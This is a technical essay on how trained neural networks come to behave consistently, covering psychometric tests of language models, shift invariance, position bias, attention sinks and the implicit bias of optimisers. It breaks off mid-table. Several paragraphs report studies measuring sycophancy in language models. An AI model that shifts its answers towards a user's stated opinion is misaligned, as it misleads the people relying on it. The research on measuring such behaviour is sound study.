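# How Trained Neural Networks Come to Behave Consistently, and How That Behaviour Is Explained

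## What a stable behavioural property is, and what would explain it

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Engineers design the calculation, collect data and choose a goal, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers, adjusting them until the program does well at the goal. Trained networks behave in regular ways that nobody programmed. A language model trained only to predict text will continue a pattern that appears in its context. A small network trained on addition can solve sums that were not in its training data. A chat assistant seems to keep roughly the same manner from one conversation to the next.

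Several fields help explain stable behaviour in neural networks. Machine learning explains how networks are trained. Mechanistic interpretability, which took much of its present form from work published in 2020, examines the numbers inside a network to find out how it computes its outputs. Psychology contributes methods for distinguishing traits from measurement artefacts, and philosophy of science has long studied what it takes to explain how something works.

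### Weights, activations and the transformer

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to an output, and it recomputes them for every input.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an output was. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that in fact came next: about 0.7 if it gave that word a probability of one half, about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Gradient descent works out, for each weight $w$, how the loss $L$ would change if the weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

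$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over batch after batch of data. It starts from random weights, and a number called the seed fixes both those starting weights and the order of the data. Language models go through this twice over, first in pretraining, where they learn to predict text, and then in post-training, which turns the predictor into an assistant. At neither stage does the usual loss refer to how the network should arrive at its output.

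Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things in turn:

$$h' = h_{\text{old}} + \text{Attention}(h_{\text{old}}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

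The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head scores how well the current position matches each earlier one, turns the scores into proportions, and uses them to mix information from the earlier positions into the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because each component only adds to the stream, researchers can write the final vector as a sum of contributions and examine what each one does.

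Researchers mostly find this out by intervening in the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with something uninformative, such as its average value. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs, say a question about France and the same question about Italy, and copies one activation from one run into the other to see whether the answer changes. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, and some vectors shift the model's apparent character. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses the measurement in both ablation and patching as the score on the untouched run minus the score on the altered one.

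### A behaviour is a score over a class of inputs

That subtraction only makes sense if there is a score. Barez and colleagues therefore define a behaviour as a set of prompts together with a scalar metric on the model's output. A behavioural property in this sense is a regularity in the metric over the set. For copying, the prompts might be sequences of the form A B C A B, built from arbitrary tokens, and the metric might be the probability the model gives to C. "The model is sycophantic" becomes a property of this kind only when someone supplies both prompts in which a user states an opinion and a rule for scoring how far the answer moves towards that opinion. A different set of prompts may well give a different property under the same name.

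Calling such a property stable means that it survives some change, and there are four changes worth keeping apart.

A property has the most familiar kind of stability, stability under changes of input, if its score holds up when someone rewords the prompt, swaps the task or opens a fresh conversation. It is stable under changes of internal activity if it persists when someone disturbs the activations partway through, keeping the input and weights the same. Copying in a small transformer has the first kind of stability but not the second, because it works for almost any tokens but is badly damaged by ablating a handful of attention heads.

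A behaviour can also be stable under further training, which changes the weights. Two models that don't give dangerous answers about biology could look identical on an ordinary test set but differ in this kind of stability. Developers can train a finished model to stop giving such answers, which may suppress the behaviour but leave the knowledge in place. Or they can filter the material out before pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues report that the filtered models never acquired the knowledge, so it was hard to bring out with hostile fine-tuning.

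The last kind is stability across seeds, which means that the property reappears when the same architecture is trained again on the same data from different random initial weights. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) compared repeated runs and found that capabilities generally appeared at similar stages of training, though some runs differed substantially. A model from one of these outlying runs can produce consistent outputs and still have a property that models from the other runs lack.

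### Is there a regularity to explain?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the search for a mechanism typically begins with characterising the phenomenon. This step is easy to skip when the phenomenon already has a familiar name, such as personality. Researchers have given language models the questionnaires that psychologists give people, found consistent scores, and interpreted the scores as traits. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain the general worry about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test validated on humans relies on assumptions about how humans produce their answers, and those assumptions may not hold for language models.

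There were early signs that models' answers were unstable. Trivial edits, such as new option labels, can make models change their answers more than 70% of the time, according to research reviewed in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025). But there may still be a trait that this noise obscures.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested the defence with an old device from human psychometrics. Good questionnaires include reversed items. "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism and "I keep my cool" counts against it, so an anxious respondent agrees with one and disagrees with the other, while a respondent who simply favours high numbers agrees with both. Let $\theta$ be the respondent's trait level, $b$ its bias towards one end of the scale, and $m$ the scale's midpoint. Apart from noise, the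 average answer is $F = \theta + b$ on ordinary items and $R = 2m - \theta + b$ on reversed ones. Half the difference then isolates the trait and half the sum isolates the bias:

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every item gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Scoring only the ordinary items would make it look anxious, and scoring only the reversed items would make it look calm.

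Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism) to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. If traits drive the differences between respondents, $F$ and $R$ should correlate negatively. The correlation was negative for people on every trait, from −0.69 to −0.82, but positive for models, from +0.61 to +0.81. Under the measurement model, bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation between respondents, where $\rho$ is this correlation. That share is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five models gave the same number to every item, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation.

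The same study explains why the scores had looked reliable. Across 29 instruments, including questionnaires and risk-taking tasks, the consistency of a model's answers fell almost linearly as the proportion of reversed items rose (r = −0.95). On instruments with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of internal consistency, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would ordinarily take as a sign of a coherent trait, but the consistency disappeared on balanced instruments. Proprietary models showed less bias than open ones, though still more than the average person.

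The bias was stable within a model, in both direction and size, at least among instruments of a similar type. The regularity in the data was therefore a tendency to favour one end of a scale, and a researcher who searched the network for the source of its neuroticism would not have been explaining that tendency.

A questionnaire could also fail by giving stable scores that don't predict behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that post-training made self-reported traits more stable, but only about 24% of the links between traits and behavioural tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that human studies would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score but barely changed its sycophancy.

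One could object that broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards the specific thing they were about to do. The four tasks covered risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias, and each model was tested under 54 combinations of settings and wording. Stated intention correlated +0.47 with sycophantic behaviour when the questions and the task were in the same conversation, which is as strong as the typical human figure, but −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour in either arrangement.

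The study also checked whether the behaviour itself repeated. For each model, the researchers correlated behaviour across the two arrangements under matched settings. The correlation was +0.98 for implicit bias, +0.45 for honesty, and −0.02 for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had primed the sycophancy, because a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it. The pattern in implicit bias was robust but perverse, since a model sorted words more stereotypically under the settings in which it declared a stronger intention to be fair. Of these behaviours, only implicit bias has a good claim to be stable when the conversation changes. Sycophancy, as measured here, would have to be described together with the preceding text before anyone could sensibly ask what produces it.

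Language models' self-descriptions can fail to match their behaviour even when the questions use terms designed for models rather than humans. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each to 25 models 30 times. The resulting scales were highly consistent (alpha of at least 0.93), but their average correlation with human ratings of the same models' behaviour was 0.09. The raters and a panel of AI judges agreed with each other at 0.51, so the models did differ in detectable ways. Self-reported verbosity came closest to matching the ratings, at 0.40, but with 25 models the uncertainty on that figure still includes zero.

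This shows only that asking models about their dispositions is a poor way to find any, not that they have none. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour directly. They gathered 345,667 records of models working through tasks step by step with tools, and analysed a sample of 27,803 covering 80 models. From each record they computed 318 features, some about actions (such as how often planning follows a failed check) and some about word use, and adjusted them for the task and the surrounding software. They first kept the 179 features that were reproducible for the same model on the same kind of task, then the 118 of those that ranked models similarly across tasks, and finally the 79 of those that also distinguished between models.

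These 79 features are real regularities under changes of input, and they are almost unrelated to how the models describe themselves. The factors that summarise them had an average absolute correlation of 0.11 with Big Five scores. The features are also less consistent than the word "trait" suggests. To pass the last test, a feature needed only a tenth of its remaining variation to lie between models, so up to nine tenths could lie between runs of the same model. The analysis also covers only one of the four kinds of stability, since it did not involve disturbing the activations, training the models further or retraining them from new seeds.

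Regularities also vary widely in how specific they are to a particular model. *Strangers to Themselves*, a 2026 paper on what models can report about their own behaviour, puts the model-specific share of reliably measurable variation at about 0.04 for capability tests, where largely the same subjects are hard for different models, and about 0.97 for evaluations of how agents apply policies. The explanation for the shared difficulty of a subject presumably lies in what the models have in common, and the explanation for the policy differences in what sets them apart.

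### How it works and how it came about

Once we have identified a regularity, we can ask how the network's mechanism (its parts and the way they act together) produces the behaviour, and how training produced that mechanism. Saying that the model predicts the next token, or multiplies matrices, answers neither question. Millière and Buckner call treating such descriptions as explanations the re-description fallacy, since even a complete mathematical statement of the network as one function would not help explain why it behaves as it does in a particular context.

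Even a detailed explanation of how a trained network produces a behaviour does not explain how training gave it that behaviour. Copying is an example. Researchers know in some detail how a two-layer transformer made only of attention heads continues A B C A B with C. A head in the first layer writes information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also carries a trace of B. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position carrying that trace and raises the probability of C as the next token. Ablating the second head in the finished network shows that copying now depends on it. As Barez and colleagues note, it does not show that the formation of this circuit gave the network the ability to copy, nor does it show which features of the data or the architecture made the circuit form. Researchers would have to watch the training run or, better, alter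 it and see what changes.

Now suppose researchers knew the training history but could not look inside the finished network. Saved copies from the training run show that copying appears abruptly, and a second run with altered data shows which kinds of text it depends on. The researchers could then predict and perhaps prevent the behaviour without knowing which heads carry it out, or whether the network matches only the last token or a longer stretch of preceding text. More than one algorithm can produce the same outputs on every sequence tried so far, and a record of when the ability appeared does not show which one the network learned.

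## Behaviour built in by the architecture

A network's architecture, the calculation that engineers design before training sets the weights, can affect its behaviour to different degrees. It may guarantee a property, which then holds for every setting of the weights, including the random ones that training starts from. It may make a property easy to learn, so that training tends to produce it even from data that don't favour it. Or it may only allow the property, in which case some weights produce it and others don't, and the explanation has to come from the data and the training procedure.

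### When an image moves by one pixel

Researchers long assumed that convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, would give the same answer wherever an object sat in the picture. The assumption started from sound algebra. A convolution slides one small set of weights $w$ along its input $x$, so that the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_k w_k\, x_{i+k}$$

Now move the input one place to the right, so that $x'_i = x_{i-1}$. The new output is

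$$y'_i = \sum_k w_k\, x'_{i+k} = \sum_k w_k\, x_{i+k-1} = y_{i-1}$$

which is the old output moved one place to the right. This property is equivariance, and it holds for any weights, because no step used their values. Adding up the outputs over all positions then gives invariance, a total that does not change at all when the input moves.

For example, a layer might take a signal of eight numbers that wraps round at the ends, subtract each value from the next, and replace negative results with zero. Its output is then positive only where the signal rises.

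| | Input | Full output | Every second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Moved right by one | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |

The two full outputs are shifted copies of each other, and each adds up to 2. But image classifiers save computation by keeping only every second value, usually several times between the image and the answer. The last column shows the result, with no rises detected in the original signal and two in the moved one.

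Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed a forerunner of convolutional networks, wrote in the 1980s that a shift in position would not affect the final response. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six trained classifiers on 1,000 images, shifting each image by one pixel. They fixed the shift in advance rather than searching for one that would fool the network. When they shrank the images and placed them on a black background, the top answer changed for up to about 30% of them. With ordinary training-style crops, it changed for about 5–14%. In one classifier, repeated subsampling in effect kept one position in 60 along each axis, so an unchanged answer was mathematically guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600.

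These classifiers had also trained on randomly shifted crops, which should have taught them the invariance to shifts that their architecture did not guarantee. Azulay and Weiss found that this worked only for images much like the training images, whereas an architectural guarantee would cover any image.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before discarding values. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) built this step into existing classifiers. In the example above, replacing each output by a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour before discarding values leaves ¼ ¼ ¼ ¼ for the original signal and 0 ½ 0 ½ for the moved one. The values still differ, but their totals are now equal. In ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the strongest blur improved accuracy and made answers to two shifted copies of an image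 agree 2.1 percentage points more often. Doubling the number of layers increased agreement by only 0.6 points.

Blurring reduced the problem but did not remove it. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, instead used a rule that keeps the same set of values wherever the image lies. The network's answers for shifted copies of an image then agreed 100% of the time, even before training, as expected if the architecture guarantees agreement. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extended the result to shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

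Image transformers lose the property for a different reason. They cut the picture into patches, so a one-pixel shift changes what each patch contains. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a redesigned version that gives the same answer about 99% of the time when the image is shifted by a fractional number of pixels and wrapped round at the edges.

### Why early and late tokens count for more

In text-generating transformers, a causal mask stops each position from using information from later ones, so nothing in the second half of a prompt can change what the network computes for the first half. In networks with many layers, the mask also tends to give early tokens more influence than later ones.

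If every attention head spreads its weight evenly over the positions it can read, as heads roughly do before training, then the last of three positions draws a third of its content from each token after one layer. In the second layer, it averages the three positions again. Token 1 now makes up all of the first position, half of the second and a third of the last, so its share of the last position rises to $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13)/3$, or 61%.

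| Layers | Share kept from the previous layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | none | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | none | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 2 | half | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network made only of attention, and under mild limits on the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. Position encodings, which give the network information about the order of tokens, can pull the other way. One type subtracts a penalty $m$ from the attention score for every token of distance. With this penalty and $t$ layers, the most influential token lies roughly

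$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back. For ten layers, that is about 95 tokens when $m = 0.1$ and about 15 when $m = 0.5$. Rotary encoding, the type most current models use, rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on position, and has a similar but weaker effect.

Wu and colleagues trained small networks to look up the label of an item in a list of eight. The right item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the training data gave no reason to favour any position. The networks were still more accurate when the answer came early, and this preference was stronger in deeper networks. Both encodings reduced it. These results are good evidence that the preference comes from the architecture, at least in networks this small.

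Large models do not collapse onto the first token as the theorem predicts, which Wu and colleagues acknowledged. The theorem leaves out the residual stream, through which each position keeps some of its earlier content. The last row of the table shows that when half the content carries over, the middle token has the least influence. Large models often show the same U-shape in their accuracy, since they tend to find information more reliably at the start or end of a long prompt, a pattern known as "lost in the middle".

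Even with an even split, the first token would eventually dominate in a deep network. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore measured how much each layer of ten pretrained models adds to the stream. They used these measurements to predict the influence of each position, then compared the prediction with how strongly the model's output responded to small changes in each input token. They defined the error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the observed influence, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 for an even split and 0.09 with the measured values. They also strengthened or weakened the attention layers' contribution in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

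The measured values come from trained models, so they could reflect learning as well as design. Chowdhury (2026) raised this objection in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* and examined a 24-layer model with random weights. The model already showed the U-shape, with or without rotary encoding. Pretraining deepened it, increasing the ratio of influence between the most and least influential positions from about 100 to about 1,000.

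Neither study shows that low influence causes poor retrieval, and training can improve retrieval from the middle of a text. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows one model, Hunyuan-A13B, through further training on long texts. At first, the model predicted answers worst when the relevant passage lay 30–80% of the way through the text. This weakness shrank substantially as training continued, so the architecture does not guarantee it.

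### Attention sinks

Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, which is usually a marker with no meaning of its own. This pattern is called an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in one layer.

The usual explanation starts with softmax, the function that turns a head's scores $s_j$ into weights $a_j$. The head then adds up the value vectors $v_j$, which carry the content of each position, in those proportions:

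$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

A head's attention weights always sum to one. For example, a head that attends to apostrophes may receive a first token and three words, none of which contains an apostrophe. Lowering all four scores equally doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Four scores of −100 give each position 25% of the weight, as four zeros would. The head would then add an average of irrelevant words to the residual stream. It can avoid this if one position has a value vector close to zero and a much higher score than the rest. If the first token has such a value vector and a score of 5, and each word has a score of 0, the first token gets 98% of the weight and the head writes almost nothing.

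The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it, while the causal mask keeps its vector from depending on the text that follows. Wu and colleagues note that when the mask limits each position to a short window of recent tokens, the sink stays on the first token of the whole text. When the mask instead lets every position attend to a whole opening passage, sinks form on all the tokens of that passage.

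*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how trained models make such a position easy to find. Early MLP layers produce very large activations at a few tokens. The rescaling step before attention then turns these into nearly the same vector whatever the prompt, which gives attention heads a fixed target to match.

Heads in trained models do seem to use sinks as an off switch. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and a head in Llama 2 that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. Ran-Milo also proved that some tasks require a sink. In the task studied, a softmax network must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer network put noticeable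 weight on ordinary tokens when there was no trigger, it would have to map their content to almost nothing to output zero, but it needs that content at the trigger. So as its error shrinks, nearly all of its attention must go to the first token wherever there is no trigger. For deeper networks, the proof shows only that some layer must have a sink at some position, and one head in a trained four-layer network had none.

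### Removing the sink by changing the design

Researchers can test what produces sinks by changing one feature of the design, training again and seeing whether the sink comes back. Finding a sink in another large transformer does not identify the cause, because nearly all of these models have sinks and also share softmax, an always-present first token and broadly similar training. Ablating a sink shows only what the finished model depends on, as with the copying heads.

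Ran-Milo replaced softmax attention with ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero at once, in networks trained on the trigger task. These networks solved the task about as well as those with softmax and formed no attention sinks.

Qiu and colleagues worked at a much larger scale and kept softmax. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model learns to compute from the current token, so a head could contribute nothing regardless of which tokens it attended to. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models also predicted text better.

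A retrained network differs from the original in all its weights, and a gate adds parameters and flexibility as well as an off switch. A single before-and-after comparison would therefore be open to several readings. The variants that Qiu and colleagues trained help to separate them:

| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head, computed from the current token | 4.8% |
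| The same, but with a single number per head | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% |
| Computed from the current token, but never below one half | 45.1% |

The gate in the last row still improved prediction, but it could not shut a head off, and the sink remained almost intact. Where the sink did disappear, extra parameters or better training are therefore unlikely to be the reason. The causal mask was present throughout, so its pull towards early tokens is not enough to produce strong sinks. Another variant gated the value vectors, which reduced the largest activations from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token still drew 29.7% of attention. Enormous activations may help sinks form, but sinks can form without activations on that scale.

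*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes another redesign, which gives each head an extra slot in the softmax that corresponds to no token. In some heads the slot absorbed most of the sink's attention, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Training can evidently still produce a sink at the first token when the head has another place to put the weight.

Softmax may not be the only source of such patterns. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token also dominates in Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running state instead of using softmax attention, and that this dominance increases in later layers. Ran-Milo had listed Mamba among the designs without sinks. The paper uses an adapted measure, computed from a reconstruction of how much each token contributes, so the pattern may resemble transformer sinks less closely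 than the shared name suggests.

### The same design trained on other data

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters from scratch, each on different memory tasks using lists of 64 nouns. Models trained to recall the whole list in any order did so almost perfectly and tended to begin with the first items. Models trained to recall only the last one to seven items were best on the most recent ones. When the training combined both tasks, the GPT-2 models developed the U-shape, recalling items at the beginning and end of the list best, while Llama still recalled nearly everything but now began from either end.

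Architecture also mattered. T5, whose encoder reads the list in both directions, showed no preference for the beginning when trained to recall the whole list. Attention sinks formed on every task, but disrupting the layers that contained them significantly harmed recall of the whole list and not of the last few items. The disruption affected entire attention layers, so it is only rough evidence about the sinks.

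Wu and colleagues found a similar dependence on data in their label-lookup task. Networks with position encodings showed the lost-in-the-middle pattern when the training answers were always at the first or last position, but not when the answers were spread evenly. The architecture and the data together still do not fully determine a network's behaviour, because many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data and the optimiser finds only one of them.

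## How training selects one solution among many

A small transformer can learn to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, accepting (()()) and rejecting ))((. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses a version of this task in which the training data leave out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Two rules then classify every training example correctly. One checks the nesting, and the other only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Of the 100 networks that Wang and Murfet trained on these data, most accepted strings like ))(( and some rejected them.

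Both rules give the same loss, so the training data underdetermine the network. The explanation for why a particular network follows one of them has to come from the rest of the training process, such as where the weights start, how the optimiser moves them, or how many settings of the weights carry out each rule.

### Two weights and one example

The smallest case has two weights and the output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target 2, so the squared error is

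$$L = (w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$$

Every point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fits perfectly. But these solutions give different outputs for other inputs, such as (1, 0), where the output is $w_1$ and could be any number.

The starting weights determine which solution gradient descent reaches. The slope of the loss is $2(w_1 + w_2 - 2)$ for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. A run that starts at (0, 0) keeps the weights equal and ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (1, 0) keeps a difference of 1 and ends at (1.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 0), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 1.5.

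In both runs the weights move straight towards the line and stop at its nearest point. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives the general result that, for a linear model with squared error, gradient descent ends at the perfect solution closest to its starting point. If the weights start at zero, that is the solution with the smallest weights, even though the loss does not penalise large weights. Researchers call this kind of tendency an implicit bias.

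Weight decay makes the preference explicit by adding a penalty, here $\mu(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. Each step now also multiplies the difference between the weights by $1 - 2\eta\mu$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so the difference shrinks towards zero. Both runs end at the same point, $w_1 = w_2 = 2/(2+\mu)$, or about 0.95 each when $\mu = 0.1$. The final weights no longer depend on the starting weights, but the fit is slightly worse.

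Forgetting takes much longer than fitting. With $\eta = \mu = 0.1$, the gap between the sum of the weights and its final value shrinks by 42% each step, while the difference between the weights shrinks by only 2%. The network fits its example within about ten steps, but its outputs on new inputs are still changing a hundred steps later. A similar delay appears in grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

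In this example the penalised loss has a single lowest point. A deep network's loss can have many separate low points even with weight decay, and bracket networks trained with weight decay still learned different rules.

### The maximum margin

Classification needs separate treatment because its usual loss may have no minimum. Take a linear classifier that computes the score $w \cdot x$ and chooses a class by its sign. Let $u$ be the score of a training example, with the sign flipped for examples of the negative class, so that $u > 0$ means a correct answer. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-u})$. If some $w$ classifies every example correctly (the data are then linearly separable), scaling it up always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the size of the weights without limit. The classifications depend only on the direction of $w$, and many directions classify every example correctly.

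Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent approaches one particular direction:

$$\frac{w(t)}{\|w(t)\|} \to \frac{\hat w}{\|\hat w\|}, \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ such that } u_i \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i$$

This is the maximum-margin direction. Among all weight vectors of a given length, it makes the lowest score in the training set as high as possible.

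Two examples of the positive class, $a = (2, 1)$ and $b = (1, 5)$, show why. At zero weights both count equally in the gradient, so the first step goes in the direction (3, 6) and increases the second weight twice as much as the first. But an example's influence on the gradient falls off roughly as $e^{-u}$, where $u$ is its score. When $a$ has a score of 10 and $b$ a score of 14, $a$ counts about 55 times as much, and at scores of 20 and 28 about 3,000 times. From then on almost every step goes along (2, 1), which is the maximum-margin direction for these data. Training never reverses the early lean towards the second weight, but the lean becomes a smaller part of the weight vector as the vector grows.

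The vector grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, so the error in its direction shrinks as $1/\log t$. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, as $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why accuracy on new data can keep improving when the training error is already zero and the training loss is tiny.

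The theorem assumes separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail, a small fixed step size and a classifier with no constant term. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that the result holds for linear networks of any depth but fails for losses whose tails fall off too slowly. Weight decay leads to the same direction in the limit as the penalty approaches zero, but a nonzero penalty generally leads to a different one.

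Changing the optimiser also changes which solution training selects. Adam, a standard choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. It favours the direction that achieves the required scores while keeping the largest weight as small as possible. For $a$ and $b$, that direction is (1, 1), whereas gradient descent favours (2, 1). The new input (2, −3) scores +1 in gradient descent's direction and −1 in Adam's, so two classifiers that correctly classify the same training data put it in different classes. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the result for Adam to a class of deep networks, assuming that the step size decays and the direction converges. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), the direction Adam favours also depends on the schedule of step sizes.

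### How far the result reaches into deep networks

The extensions to nonlinear networks began with homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$ for some fixed $k$. Plain ReLU networks without residual connections are mostly of this kind. Vardi explains that once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the full weight vector converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though such a point need not even be a local optimum. *Position* (2026) recounts some direct evidence of a tendency towards larger margins in practice, from Lyu and Li, who found that margins in small image classifiers kept growing after the training error reached zero.

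*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks with residual connections, provided that training first reaches a sufficiently low loss. Its conditions exclude normalisation layers and softmax attention, and therefore standard transformers. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a maximum-margin bias for attention, but in a minimal model of copying and under explicit assumptions. In that model, the attention scores grow until the head attends only to the true match.

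The classical theorem also applies only to data on which the loss can be driven to zero. No setting of the weights can do this on a large body of ordinary text, because the same opening words can continue in several ways. For a pretrained language model, the maximum margin is therefore better treated as an example of how an optimiser can lead to one solution among many than as an established account of the solution it reached.

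These theorems also describe what training approaches if it runs indefinitely. In a run of realistic length, the solution can depend on the size of the initial weights, as Vardi discusses for networks that multiply pairs of weights together. Large initial weights lead to a solution with small coefficients overall, while small initial weights lead to one that uses few inputs.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) explains how two-layer networks learn when their initial weights are very small. Each hidden neuron starts with almost no output. In the standard case, it grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to how well its output matches the remaining error. Suppose two neurons start at size 0.001 and one matches the error twice as well as the other. When the better-matched neuron reaches size 1, the other has reached only about 0.03. The first neuron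 then corrects its part of the error, the loss drops sharply, and the process repeats with the remaining neurons and the error that is left. The network therefore learns features one at a time in a predictable order, with long plateaus in the loss between them. A feature that would have worked equally well can go unlearned because it grew more slowly.

### Counting the solutions

Another account of the choice looks at how much room each solution takes up among all possible weights. Near a solution with loss $L^*$, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $L^*$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume behaves, apart from a logarithmic factor, as

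$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the permitted excess loss multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, which is about a thousandth for $\lambda = 10$ and about a billionth of a billionth for $\lambda = 60$.

In the two-weight example, the good settings form a strip along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The strip's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. If a second training example fixed both weights, the good settings would form an ellipse with an area proportional to $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ would be 1. In general, a solution with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$ if the loss rises quadratically in every direction around it. Neural networks usually have lower values because their weights can change in many directions without affecting the loss, which researchers call degeneracy.

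Degeneracy matters in Bayesian learning, which keeps every setting of the weights and gives each one a probability according to how well it predicted the $n$ training examples. The total probability of the region around a solution is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is its free energy. Sumio Watanabe, who founded this branch of statistics, showed that for large $n$

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

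plus smaller terms. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.100 and $\lambda = 10$, while solution B has a loss of 0.099 and $\lambda = 60$.

| Training examples | Solution | $nL$ | $\lambda \log n$ | Free energy |
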